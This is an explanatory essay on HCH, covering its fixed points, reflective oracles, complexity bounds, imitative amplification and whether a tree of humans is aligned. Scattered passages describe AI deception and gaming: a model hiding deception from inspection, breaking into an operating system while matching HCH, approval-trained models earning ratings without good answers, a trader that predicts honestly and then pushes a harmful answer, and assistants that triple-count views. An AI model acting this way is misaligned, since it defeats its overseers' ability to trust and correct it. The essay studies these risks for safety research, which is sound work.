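But the size of a question is hard to define. For factorials, the number itself can serve as the size. Counting characters fails even for 351 × 5019, because H's last sub-question, 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019, is longer than the original question. Many useful sub-questions are also broader than the original. Mathematicians, for example, sometimes prove a result by first proving a more general one. And in Christiano's example of political economy, a sensible person would start by asking how to approach such questions, which hardly seems like a smaller question.

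A depth counter avoids the need to compare questions. If H gets a question marked 10, he can ask only questions marked 9 or lower, and a copy who gets a question marked 0 has to answer it alone. Every H then has exactly one solution, because no chain of consultations can be longer than the number on the first question. Vaniver mentioned passing along numbers of this kind.

But the answer may now depend on that number. The H who reverses answers gives one answer when his question is marked 10 and the opposite when it is marked 9, and the definition of HCH gives no reason to prefer either number. The copies also know how many levels remain, so the assumption that H behaves the same at every level no longer holds. Knowing this can stop a copy with two levels left from beginning a plan that needs five, but it can also make him guess at something he would otherwise have asked about.

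Vaniver's other way to catch circles is to pass along the whole chain of earlier questions, but reading the chain takes time. If each question has 20 words, a copy 100 levels down has 2,000 words to read. At 250 words a minute, that takes eight of his 15 minutes. He would also find no circle in the search above 1,000, because no question there repeats.

Developers could instead cut the tree off at some depth without telling the copies. A call budget also limits depth, because each level of a chain uses at least one call. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, a finite amount of computation would be enough. It noted that such a guarantee requires defining what the tree does with a finite number of calls, not only what it does without a limit.

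For a well-founded question, some finite number of calls is enough to produce HCH's answer. For the H who reverses answers, no such number exists, because a budget of 1,000 calls gives the opposite answer to a budget of 1,001. Even a well-founded question can need a deeper tree than the chosen limit allows. In the factorial example, H then admits that he doesn't know. A less careful copy who got 2! at the bottom might guess, and the copies above him would multiply his answer by 3 and then by 4 without realizing it was a guess.

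### Random answers and reflective oracles

Allowing random answers leaves H free to ask whatever he likes. It also guarantees that the equation has a solution, as Christiano had noted for considered judgment using Brouwer's theorem. For a single yes-or-no question, this can be shown on a graph with the probability that the machine says yes on the horizontal axis and the probability that H then says yes on the vertical axis. Because H hears a limited number of random answers, his probability changes continuously with the machine's. A continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

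The curve may meet the diagonal more than once. Suppose H asks the machine the same question three times and gives the majority answer. If the machine answers yes with probability p, H answers yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. This equals p when p is 0, one half or 1, so the equation has three solutions: a machine that always answers no, one that flips a fair coin, and one that always answers yes.

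In a bounded tree, the bottom copies together determine the answer. If each bottom copy says yes with probability 60%, and every H above them gives the majority answer of three copies, the probability of a yes rises level by level to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8%. Six levels up, the first H is in effect counting the votes of 729 copies, and their slight shared leaning has become near certainty. This assumes that each copy answers independently. If a program stored the first answer and reused it, as Ought's *Patchwork* does, H would get the same answer three times.

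Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, dealt with a similar problem in programs that try to predict one another. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if they choose the same side, and the second wins if they don't. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other's choices. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first player would have predicted that and chosen tails too. No pair of choices is consistent, for the same reason that the H who reverses answers has no ordinary solution.

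Their solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program gives the oracle another program, M, and a probability, p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, so the correct answer would be no. If the oracle returned yes 30% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 70%, so the oracle should have returned yes every time. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and either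 answer is allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. They use a more general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, because Brouwer's can't handle the correct answer jumping from no to yes as the probability passes p. The version they use allows a range of values at the jump.

HCH doesn't need the stronger theorem, because H hears only individual answers, not their probabilities. To estimate a probability near one half with a typical error of 0.001, he would have to ask the same question about 250,000 times. A program with a reflective oracle could get about as close with ten questions, since each one halves the range of possible values.

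The oracle still leaves some questions open. An extended version of the conditions, which also covers programs that run forever, allows the oracle any answer about a program that never produces an output. For example, a program could search upwards from 1,000 for a number with the rare property and output 1 if it finds one. If there is no such number, the program never produces an output, so the oracle may answer yes or no, just as both answers satisfied H's equation.

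There are also many reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues show that programs that use one to choose their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players flip a fair coin, but other games have several. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and will crash unless both keep left or both keep right. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. Both flipping a fair coin is a third, although they would then crash half the time. Each equilibrium comes from a different reflective oracle, and the definition of a reflective oracle allows all three.

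They show how to find a suitable oracle for a finite set of questions, provided the programs never ask about anything outside the set. The method turns the problem into a game with n × (2B + 1) players, where n is the number of questions and B is the most times any program consults the oracle. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives the oracle's probabilities. The program that contradicts the oracle's answer needs a game with three players, while a set of 100 questions with up to ten consultations each would need 2,100.

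*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles from two possible outputs to larger alphabets, which brings them closer to HCH, whose answers are text. It also describes strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know what game they are playing. A program can approach these strategies by repeatedly revising its guesses, but it may never be possible to tell that the guesses are final.

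These results are about whether consistent answers exist, and they don't make random answers useful to someone who wants to know his own enlightened judgment. A coin flip satisfies the equation for the H who reverses answers, but it hardly seems to be what he would conclude after years of careful thought.

### How depth and message size limit the tree

When every chain ends, it makes sense to ask how hard a problem the tree can solve. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replaces H with a program that can solve the problems in a class called P. These are the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. His results are lower bounds on what HCH can solve, so it may be able to do more.

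| Who answers | Class | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | P | Problems as described above |
| Weak HCH, first proof | PSPACE | Problems that need a moderate amount of memory, however long they take |
| Weak HCH, second proof | EXP | Problems that may take exponentially many steps |
| Strong HCH | R | Every problem that some program always answers correctly in the end |

Depth provides the extra steps, since each copy can carry out one step of a program and leave the rest to others. In the first proof, message size limits the memory because each copy has to write out everything the program is storing. In the second proof, a message holds only the original problem and one or two numbers. A 100-digit number can label any of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, but the numbers have to be short enough for H to read, so this method doesn't work for programs whose steps need longer numbers. Pointers remove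 that restriction. Each problem needs only a finite depth, though no single depth is enough for all of them.

One commenter argued against reading these results literally, because complexity classes describe how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, whereas people have fixed limits. The commenter could solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is probably outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. The commenter took the proofs as an analogy for how each scheme is meant to outperform a person. But they work by simulating computers step by step, which isn't how the commenter expected any of the schemes to work in practice, and the commenter found them less convincing than a similar proof about debate.

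Another comment argued from the same results that nobody can build a system that implements HCH's fixed point, because HCH at that point could solve large problems outside P, which a real machine can't do in a reasonable time. The commenter found this worrying because the existing arguments for the safety of such schemes are about the system at its fixed point. The PSPACE result supports this conclusion only if PSPACE contains problems outside P, which is widely believed but unproven. Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains such problems, so the second result makes the argument stronger. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the fixed point don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes, but he thought researchers would need guarantees that also hold for a system that hasn't reached the fixed point.

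## HCH as the fixed point of imitative amplification

A developer can train a model towards HCH's answers without building the tree. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answers that H gives when he can consult that same model. If the model matched H's answers exactly, it would satisfy the equation that defines HCH.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to a model M. In the earlier notation, Amp(M)'s answer to a question Q is Hᴹ(Q). M is trained to imitate Amp(M). This target changes during training, because every improvement in M also gives H a better assistant.

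Hubinger notes that M can answer some of the training questions in H's place, perhaps more often when M is confident, and that the resulting procedure is effectively the same.

### What perfect imitation would produce

Suppose that M₀ has learned to imitate H working alone, and that imitation is perfect in every round. Each round then adds one level to the tree whose answers the model reproduces:

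Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ),

so after n rounds the model gives the same answers as a tree of depth n. It doesn't have to run the tree to do so. It reads the question and replies, just as M₀ did.

If a round leaves the model unchanged, then M = Amp(M). That is, M(Q) = Hᴹ(Q) for every question Q, which is Christiano's equation with M in place of A.

Real training usually starts from random weights instead of a good imitation of H. If the questions are well-founded, this only slows training. H answers the easiest questions without asking anyone, M learns those answers, and H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions.

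One of the more demanding requirements is that M have enough capacity to imitate its target. cousin_it's ten-level tree does about three million years of work, and a model that matched it would have to produce the same answers in the time it takes to give one reply. The model may find shortcuts, but a deep enough tree will presumably exceed the capacity of any model of a fixed size.

M also needs training on the sub-questions that H asks. Suppose a developer trains M only on products of a three-digit and a four-digit number. To find 351 × 5019, H first asks for 300 × 5019, which is the kind of question M was trained on. He then asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019, but M was never trained on sums. If H uses M's answer anyway, he will get the wrong product, and M will learn to imitate it.

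The chains of questions should also end. If H passes every question to the model unchanged and repeats its answer, a model that always outputs "banana" already imitates its target perfectly, so training will never change it.

Hubinger says that M reaches HCH only in the limit where it predicts perfectly on every possible input, which would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

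### Testing the loop with a program in H's place

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested whether this kind of training gets close to its limit in practice. They used five puzzles whose answers a computer can check, and had a short program play H instead of a person.

In one puzzle, M gets a list that works like 64 numbered boxes, each containing a card with the number of a box. Every number appears on exactly one card. The task is to find the box you reach if you start at a given box and follow the cards for, say, 63 steps. The program queries M for the box 31 steps away, queries it again for the box 31 steps after that, and looks up the last card itself. M's input includes all 64 cards, while the program looks up only a few.

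If copies of the program answered these questions instead of M, 63 steps would require 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 copies. The copies at the bottom would handle three steps each and need only the cards. The question therefore has height 4, in the sense of the previous section, and M should be able to answer it after learning the four easier levels.

The other puzzles work similarly. "Calls" are the number of times the researchers consulted the program during training.

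| Puzzle | What M has to find | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The box that many steps lead to | Asks about half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by other variables | Asks for the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
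| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first stop on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all table entries that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

The program stood in for an expensive human expert, so Christiano and colleagues called it as rarely as they could. They trained a second model to predict which sub-question the program would ask next and what final answer it would give, then used this model in place of the program to produce M's training examples. Training therefore moved M toward the second model's fixed point, which is the program's fixed point only if the second model copies the program correctly.

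For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the correct answers in the ordinary way. M learned all five puzzles with at most a modest slowdown. Each question took about twice as much computation, because the system had to produce the target answer as well as learn it. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas M's training needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program. M still trained on very many examples, but the two models produced them without an expert.

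The results by depth look much like a tree growing one level at a time. In the box puzzle, the system quickly became almost perfect at journeys of two or three steps, which need no help from M, and learned longer ones later. M was always a little less accurate than Amp(M), the target it was imitating. At each depth, Amp(M) was slightly less accurate than M was one level down, because H needs several correct answers from M to produce one of his own.

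In three of the puzzles (boxes, expressions and wildcards), every chain of questions ends in a simple lookup, so only the correct answers satisfy the equation. M's accuracy on these puzzles therefore measures how close it came to the fixed point.

To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the shortest-path program first gives M the same question it received, so the chain of questions never ends. It then gets a second suggestion, either by calling M again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever M rates as closer to y. Training still worked, presumably because the program sometimes tries something new and keeps it if it seems better, while a model that already knows the shortest route gets the same route back. An endless chain would make the method fail if H only repeated M's answer, but this H can improve on it. Shortest path also needed the most calls of the five.

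### What the puzzles leave out

Christiano and colleagues say the experiment does not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they might do it. The program could always split a question and never made a mistake.

The researchers also chose the training questions so that M would get enough practice on the sub-questions. For the box puzzle, they gave each of five difficulty levels 20% of the questions. If they had picked the number of steps evenly between 2 and 63, about half the questions would have involved 32 or more steps and only 3% would have involved two or three, even though the harder questions depend on those. They started with puzzles of size 8 and increased the size to 64 as M's accuracy improved. For realistic tasks, the designer would have to find a suitable mix of questions without knowing in advance what people will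 ask.

They were still optimistic about real tasks, and gave the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask copies of M about usefulness, cost and risks. The copies could divide usefulness into likely passenger numbers, delays and the needs of particular groups, and the person would weigh the answers. This takes value judgments as well as facts, and the researchers hoped that M would learn both from how people combined its answers.

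They also argued that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, Amp(M) is still a better answerer than M, and M can learn from it. The programmers in the Relay experiment probably worked less efficiently than usual, which matters little by this standard, but they also left most of their problems unsolved, which matters more.

### Arguing from HCH to the safety of the target

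Hubinger considers HCH useful mainly because it identifies the target of training. He divides the safety of a training method into two parts. Outer alignment is whether developers would like a model that really was trying to meet the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces such a model, rather than one that does well in training for some other reason.

A model that imitated Amp(M) perfectly would answer as HCH does, so in Hubinger's view, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned. He hoped developers could make HCH aligned, because the tree consists entirely of people and developers can control what those people do. He acknowledged that people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

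Hubinger contrasted this with approval-based amplification, in which M learns to give answers that H, with M's help, would rate highly. This is close to Christiano's max-HCH. Its limit is a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, and Hubinger thought such models would very likely learn to get high ratings without giving good answers. If H wrote his own answer first and rated M's by its similarity, M would again be learning to imitate H. But H would still see M's answer before rating it, and Hubinger thought this could change H's view of what counts as similar.

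One commenter objected that no rule based only on a model's answers can guarantee safety. A model could break into the computer's operating system before each reply and still imitate HCH perfectly by giving exactly the answer HCH would have given. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can act as part of its output. This corrects the definition, but developers would also have to monitor all those channels during training.

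Another objection was that anyone can make HCH safe by telling everybody in the tree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling HCH aligned means little without also saying what it can do. Hubinger agreed, and said he meant that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe. One such instruction was not to run arbitrary programs. That is hard to reconcile with his complexity results, because strong HCH solves the hardest problems in his table by having copies run whatever program the problem requires.

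For inner alignment, Hubinger proposed that H, with the current model's help, should inspect M for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour each time the target changes. H would check, among other things, whether M chooses its answers for their similarity to HCH's or for their consequences. A model that chose answers for their consequences might give H simpler and less useful advice to make H easier to predict. Hubinger wasn't sure the inspection would work, because a deceptive model might be better at hiding its deception than H is at detecting it.

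### Whether trained models resemble HCH

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* seems to contradict the idea that training leads to HCH. Zhu writes that no agent in Christiano's process ever thinks like an HCH. Distillation produces general reinforcement learners, with no HCH-like limits on how they think. According to Zhu, the process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of a model divide up a task, but even then one should picture an AI assistant at each node, not a person.

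Some of this is compatible with Hubinger's account, which is about the answers a model gives, not how it finds them. Christiano and colleagues also expected that their trained model wouldn't generally follow the structure of the tree. M is trained only on questions and finished answers. In the box puzzle, it might learn that the cards form loops. If the starting box is on a loop of seven boxes, 63 steps go around the loop exactly nine times and end at the starting box. A model that used this pattern would give the same answer as 31 copies of the program without ever halving the number of steps.

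But Zhu and Hubinger also describe different ways to train a model. In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gets each new model started. He raises the worry that 100 rounds of pure imitation might lose many small details of what people want. Reinforcement learning is supposed to provide most of the assurance of safety. The amplified system rewards the new model, questions it about its reasoning, and punishes it if its answers reveal an attempt to undermine its overseers. Zhu calls it a common misconception that Christiano's scheme relies on imitation alone.

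Other explainers support him on this point. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification) notes that summaries often describe distillation as supervised learning, although Christiano and others working on IDA usually had reinforcement learning in mind. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, which includes Christiano's comments on a 2019 draft, quotes him as saying that he prefers to do distillation by maximizing the overseer's approval. The overseer would be a person working with a team of AI systems, because a person alone wouldn't understand what the new model was doing.

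A model trained for approval can give an answer that H would never have thought of, as long as he approves of it when he sees it. So its answers don't have to match HCH's even if training goes perfectly. Zhu still expected the model to think roughly in ways that an HCH would approve of, though he said he was confused about what this meant. This makes HCH more like a judge than a target. Hubinger's argument from HCH applies to pure imitation, so using it to defend the scheme in Zhu's FAQ seems like a mistake.

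The difference between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. One researcher pointed out to Hubinger that unless developers restrict what H does, he can use his copies to search for whichever answer he would approve of most. A model that imitates this H also imitates that search, with all its risks. The researcher thought imitation was probably safer for problems that H can split up without such a search, but worried that many problems would require one.

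### An ideal that nobody can build

Hubinger's complexity results led to the objection, described in the previous section, that safety arguments about HCH don't cover any system that can be built. One commenter replied by translating the results back into claims about people. "No machine can solve problems outside P" then becomes "no machine can solve problems that H can't solve", which is much less plausible. But the objector thought AI could probably give people only a polynomial speedup.

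The person who made this reply also defended arguments about ideal cases by comparing them to proofs in reinforcement learning. Some learning algorithms provably find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power. No real system meets those conditions, but he trusted an algorithm more if it had such a proof. Hubinger accepted the gist of the objection and wanted guarantees that hold away from the fixed point.

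The objection seems right, and it doesn't need complexity theory. Hubinger himself says the limit requires infinite data and an infinitely large model. But a model can match HCH on some questions long before it does on all of them. In the box puzzle, M₄ gives HCH's answer for 63 steps, provided each round of imitation was perfect on the sub-questions that come up.

The kind of guarantee Hubinger wanted might therefore apply only to questions up to a certain height. For those questions, it would bound how far M's answers can be from HCH's, given how accurate M's imitation is. The heights of the puzzles are known, but nobody knows the height of a question about public transport, or whether it has one, so developers couldn't yet tell which of their questions such a guarantee covers.

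They might also get more depth than they trained for. In a discussion of HCH, one commenter observed that extra depth requires more rounds of training, while extra width only requires more copies of the same model. The commenter suggested that the model could answer familiar questions immediately but split up unfamiliar ones and pass the parts to copies of itself, and that the answers could become new training examples. This would add levels where they help most, if the model can identify unfamiliar questions.

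### HCH and logical induction

H consulting HCH gives the same answers as HCH, so repeating the process doesn't improve the answers further. Some researchers have compared HCH with logical induction, a theory of reasoning in which beliefs keep improving as long as the reasoner keeps thinking.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with beliefs about mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove. For instance, before calculating the trillionth digit of π, it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. A University of Cambridge announcement for a talk on the theory, also titled *Logical Induction*, describes an algorithm that learns to use statistical summaries of this kind, to predict mathematical patterns, often long before it could prove them, and to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

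The algorithm works like a betting market. Programs called traders bet on statements, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. Traders who bet well gain influence over later prices. The prices count as rational if no trader from a broad class can keep exploiting them for profit.

To compare this with HCH, researchers can use a limited version of the reflective oracle from the previous section. An ordinary reflective oracle would be too powerful, because H could use it to learn the output of any program, however long the program took. A bounded oracle limits each program's running time and the number of further calls it can trigger. These limits correspond to H's 15 minutes and his call budget. HCH is then a person who consults such an oracle about copies of himself. A tree of copies can also serve as the oracle, if the copies carry out the programs by hand.

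The same oracle can run a market in which each trader is a strategy for answering questions. One might split every question in half, while another might slightly adjust the market's current answer. On any single day, the market is much like HCH, since it answers questions with access to its own answers. An entire HCH tree therefore corresponds to one moment in the market's history. But the market also gets feedback on some of its answers and gives more weight to the strategies that succeeded.

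HCH has no such history, because every copy is H as he was when the process began. He may not know a good way to split up a question, and he doesn't get better at it with practice. His copies could look for better strategies and recommend them to one another, but only if H thinks to ask them.

There is also a theorem that, roughly, a logical inductor trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. No similar result shows that H should trust a deeper tree more than a shallow one. But HCH requires only a way to get H's answers to questions, whereas nobody knows how to use logical induction to define what a given person would believe after more thought.

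One commenter described HCH as deliberation and logical induction as trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but a market that rewards accurate predictions may give influence to programs with goals of their own. Such a program could predict honestly for a long time and then use its influence to push through a harmful answer. It could do this only a limited number of times, but once might be enough. The person who proposed the comparison agreed that the logical induction algorithm isn't much help as a design for an AI, but defended logical induction's standard of rationality as a model of good deliberation.

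The same commenter doubted that a trader inside the market could consult the whole market, since a bounded oracle may be able to answer only about programs with smaller budgets than its own. H has the same difficulty when he has a call budget, because he can only consult copies with smaller budgets than his own. Nobody resolved this in the discussion, and the comparison remains an analogy.

### The same loop without a person

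At least one company has used the name and basic loop of Christiano's scheme for recent language models. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained by iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a model uses extra computation to find a better answer, for instance by reasoning at length, checking its work or producing several answers. The company then trains the model to give the better answer with less computation, and repeats the process.

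Deep Cogito extended the method to models of up to 671 billion parameters in *Cogito v2 Preview* (July 2025). According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, Deep Cogito's founder, Arora, compared the approach to the way AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who won a game, and most questions people ask a language model have no such rules for judging an answer.

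Deep Cogito reported that its first models outperformed other open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks. These comparisons can't show how much of the advantage came from the loop, because the models also differed in training data and other details.

In Deep Cogito's description of the loop, the model, rather than H, decides what to ask and how to combine the answers. The loop's fixed point would be a model whose immediate answer is the one it would give after thinking for longer. This is similar to Christiano's definition of considered judgment, except that the judgment is the model's. A model that makes the same mistake however long it thinks would also satisfy this condition. Hubinger's argument that the target is safe doesn't apply here, because it depends on a tree made up entirely of people.

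## What HCH is an ideal of

In arguing that imitative amplification has a safe target, Hubinger assumes that HCH is worth imitating. Researchers argued about this for years and often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of what HCH was for. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi distinguishes three of these ideas: HCH as a definition of a person's enlightened judgment, as a scheme that would be aligned if anyone could build it, and as a model of computation, like the Turing machine.

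Shimi also considered treating HCH as a scientific explanation, but rejected this because nobody has ever observed a fully considered judgment to check it against. A chemist with a theory of oxidation can check it against actual rust.

### Enlightened judgment

Without observations to check a definition against, Shimi uses a test from another researcher's agenda, under which a good definition is simple and agrees with our intuitions where we have reason to trust them. He suggests two intuitions about enlightened judgment. It should draw on many perspectives, and it shouldn't change unless new information arrives.

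HCH satisfies the second intuition by construction, because consulting it again changes nothing. Whether it satisfies the first depends on Hugh, because the equation doesn't require him to ask for a second point of view.

People often describe HCH more loosely, as what Hugh would say after thinking for 10,000 years or so. One sceptical reader saw no reason to expect this of HCH and asked where the idea had come from. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a summary of Christiano's programme, replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. With enough time, she would check them all herself. With many clones, she could have each one check a single feature of a single neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the results for each neighbourhood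 and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs, eliminating one each time, until one was left.

With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, the clones would make 180,000 checks. At 15 minutes per check, that is 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. The 6,000 neighbourhoods would need 13 rounds of pairwise comparison.

The sceptic concluded that all this assumes problems can be split into parts. Cotra agreed, adding that in Christiano's scheme the most important question to split is how good an AI's proposed action is. Another researcher in the discussion said that the comparison with a long-lived person needn't be literally true, since the argument for safety requires only that a large team of non-experts can match an expert. The sceptic found this clearer, because talk of one person thinking for a long time wrongly suggests that the two processes have a similar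 structure.

Ten thousand years of thinking is about 3.65 million days, so a tree in which each copy works for a day would need about that many copies to do the same amount of work. The table compares what happens to Hugh in each case.

| | One person for 10,000 years | Weak HCH | Strong HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps whatever he hasn't forgotten, including things he never wrote down | Only what the questions and answers contain | A copy remembers his earlier exchanges when someone returns to him |
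| Learning | Can study for decades and improve with practice | Every copy starts with Hugh's present skills | One copy can study over many sessions, but a new copy starts again |
| Fatigue | May get tired, bored or lonely | Every copy starts as rested as Hugh was | Builds up in a copy who works through many sessions |
| Character | May change beyond recognition | Every copy starts as Hugh is today | May change in a copy with a long history |

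In the house example, weak HCH seems worse in one respect than one person doing the whole search. After visiting 3,000 neighbourhoods, that person has probably learned that he cares more about noise than he expected, and he judges the rest differently. The clones all judge by the standards they had at the start. They could report that noise bothered them, but somebody would have to read the reports, change the standards and send everyone out again.

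Weak HCH seems better if Hugh's character is likely to get worse. A man who spends 10,000 years alone might become cruel or lose interest in the people he was supposed to help, and no copy in weak HCH works long enough for that to happen. In strong HCH, a copy with a long history might change in the same way. But Ought's pointers also keep the copy's earlier states available, so another copy could show his conclusions to Hugh as he was on the first day and ask whether they seem reasonable, which is impossible for the man who spends 10,000 years alone.

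Whether this is an advantage depends on whose judgment counts as enlightened. Suppose Hugh wonders whether he should become a monk. He might find out by spending ten years in a monastery, partly because the experience could turn him into someone who values silence. The copies can read and argue about monasteries, but none of them has ten years to spend in one. People who think that living the life would teach Hugh something will say that HCH leaves out part of his enlightened judgment, while those who think it would merely change his tastes will prefer the copies.

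Christiano said in the same discussion that you can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that we don't know whether it will. He also said it isn't clear what 10,000 years of human thought means, and that HCH is one way to define the phrase. People who use the phrase presume that the person stays aligned throughout, but he said that neither HCH nor somehow letting a person live that long would automatically ensure this. The comparison therefore can't show that HCH is safe, because we don't know whether the long-lived person would keep good intentions.

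If HCH did reproduce thousands of years of reflection, it ought to make a great deal of progress in philosophy. But *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists centuries' worth of philosophical progress among the things that Christiano's assistants are not meant to deliver. Zhu's benchmark there is a team of 1,000 competent people working for ten years, which might make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war or on how to do philosophy. That also happens to be 10,000 years of work, but the team's members have different knowledge and opinions, and they can remember what they did last year.

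The copies would also share Hugh's errors. Another reader asked Christiano how HCH could be a good target when nearly everyone is overconfident, even about morality, and when most professional decision theorists, in this reader's view, hold the wrong theory. A defender of the definition could say that people do correct themselves given time, and Zhu suggests that some may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long, undisturbed thought leads only to correct conclusions. A question would refute the definition if Hugh, with more time, would clearly have found his mistake, but the tree only became more certain of the mistaken answer. Such a case seems plausible if Hugh is a decision theorist with a favourite theory.

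### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the main alternative definition. Shimi explains it for a single person, as what that person would want if he had all the facts and time to consider every option, and knew himself well enough to catch his own biases. Yudkowsky's proposal is about humanity, so it also has to combine the wishes of people who disagree. HCH avoids that problem by starting with one person, Hugh, though whoever chooses him has already settled much of it.

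By definition, CEV's answer is the one the person would give after thinking for a long time, though the definition leaves open how to produce it. HCH is defined as a procedure, which leaves open what its answers will be like, so anyone who claims that they match the ones the person would reach after long thought has to argue for it.

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether he should eat fish, and his answer would depend on whether fish feel pain. CEV's answer reflects whether they actually do, since the person in its definition has all the facts. The copies in HCH have only what Hugh knows and any books and instruments the designers give them. If these don't settle the question, the copies can at best report that they are uncertain and say what Hugh should do in the meantime.

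A developer can start on HCH by putting a question to a person and recording his reply, but has no first step toward building a system that follows CEV. Shimi therefore places HCH between a purely philosophical definition such as CEV and a concrete training scheme such as iterated amplification.

HCH is also easier to prove wrong than CEV. If somebody proposes a terrible answer as humanity's CEV, a defender can always say that the extrapolation must have gone wrong, because people who knew more wouldn't want that. HCH's answer is whatever the copies say, so if that answer is terrible, HCH is a bad definition of enlightened judgment, at least for that Hugh.

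### Is a tree of people safe because it is made of people?

When Shimi treats HCH as a scheme to be built, he assumes it is aligned and asks how closely developers can approximate it and what resources that would take. He counts Ought's experiments as work on this question and says we shouldn't judge them by what they reveal about alignment. Other researchers disputed the assumption that HCH is aligned.

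Hubinger argued for HCH on the grounds that it is "just a bunch of humans after all", and that there is a strong case that suitably instructed people are aligned. He contrasted this with debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Nobody knows what perfect play in such a debate would look like, but we can at least think about the people in HCH and how they interact.

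He also explained why the ideal matters even though no system will reach it. Developers train a model to score well on some measure, and a measure that works for a weak model may fail when a stronger one pushes the score to an extreme. If the system with the best possible score is safe, the measure still works at that extreme, and a stronger model has less room to score well in the wrong way. He allowed that the model could still go wrong before reaching that score, for instance by deceiving its developers during training.

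One reader replied that human society is also made of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. HCH might likewise be dangerous in unpredictable ways.

The copies of Hugh all want the same thing, unlike people in a society, but another researcher argued from real bureaucracies that this helps less than one would hope. Most people who work in bureaucracies mean well. Some bureaucracies, such as intelligence services, exist largely to support the decisions of whoever is at the top, which makes them a lot like HCH. As far as this researcher knew, they work no better than the rest.

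The same researcher suggested one reason. A group with a single goal still has to decide where its resources should go, and prices are an efficient way to do it, though economists usually explain prices by supposing that people have different goals. A copy of Hugh who decides whether to use eight more calls on his question can't see whether a copy elsewhere in the tree needs them more, so he may waste them even if he is entirely unselfish.

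Zhu's FAQ gives an example of good intentions leading to the wrong goal. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views as a step towards this, and a second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting each view three times. Zhu accepts that after 100 layers of such delegation, the last assistant will by default have an extremely distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Christiano hopes that each assistant will also be very cautious about whether it is really helping, and will check with whoever gave it the task when it isn't sure. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme if this caution turned out to be lost through repeated delegation.

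Hubinger could accept most of this. He counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and he expects even a perfect HCH to make honest mistakes. When a critic asked why "trying" was necessary, he said that without it HCH wouldn't count as aligned. By that definition, bureaucratic waste shows only that HCH may be weak, which he thought more likely than that it is unsafe. The YouTube case is harder to classify. Nobody in it wants to deceive the operator, yet the operator receives a false number that somebody worked to produce. If larger trees made more errors of this kind, and more serious ones, knowing that everyone was trying to do what we want would not be very reassuring.

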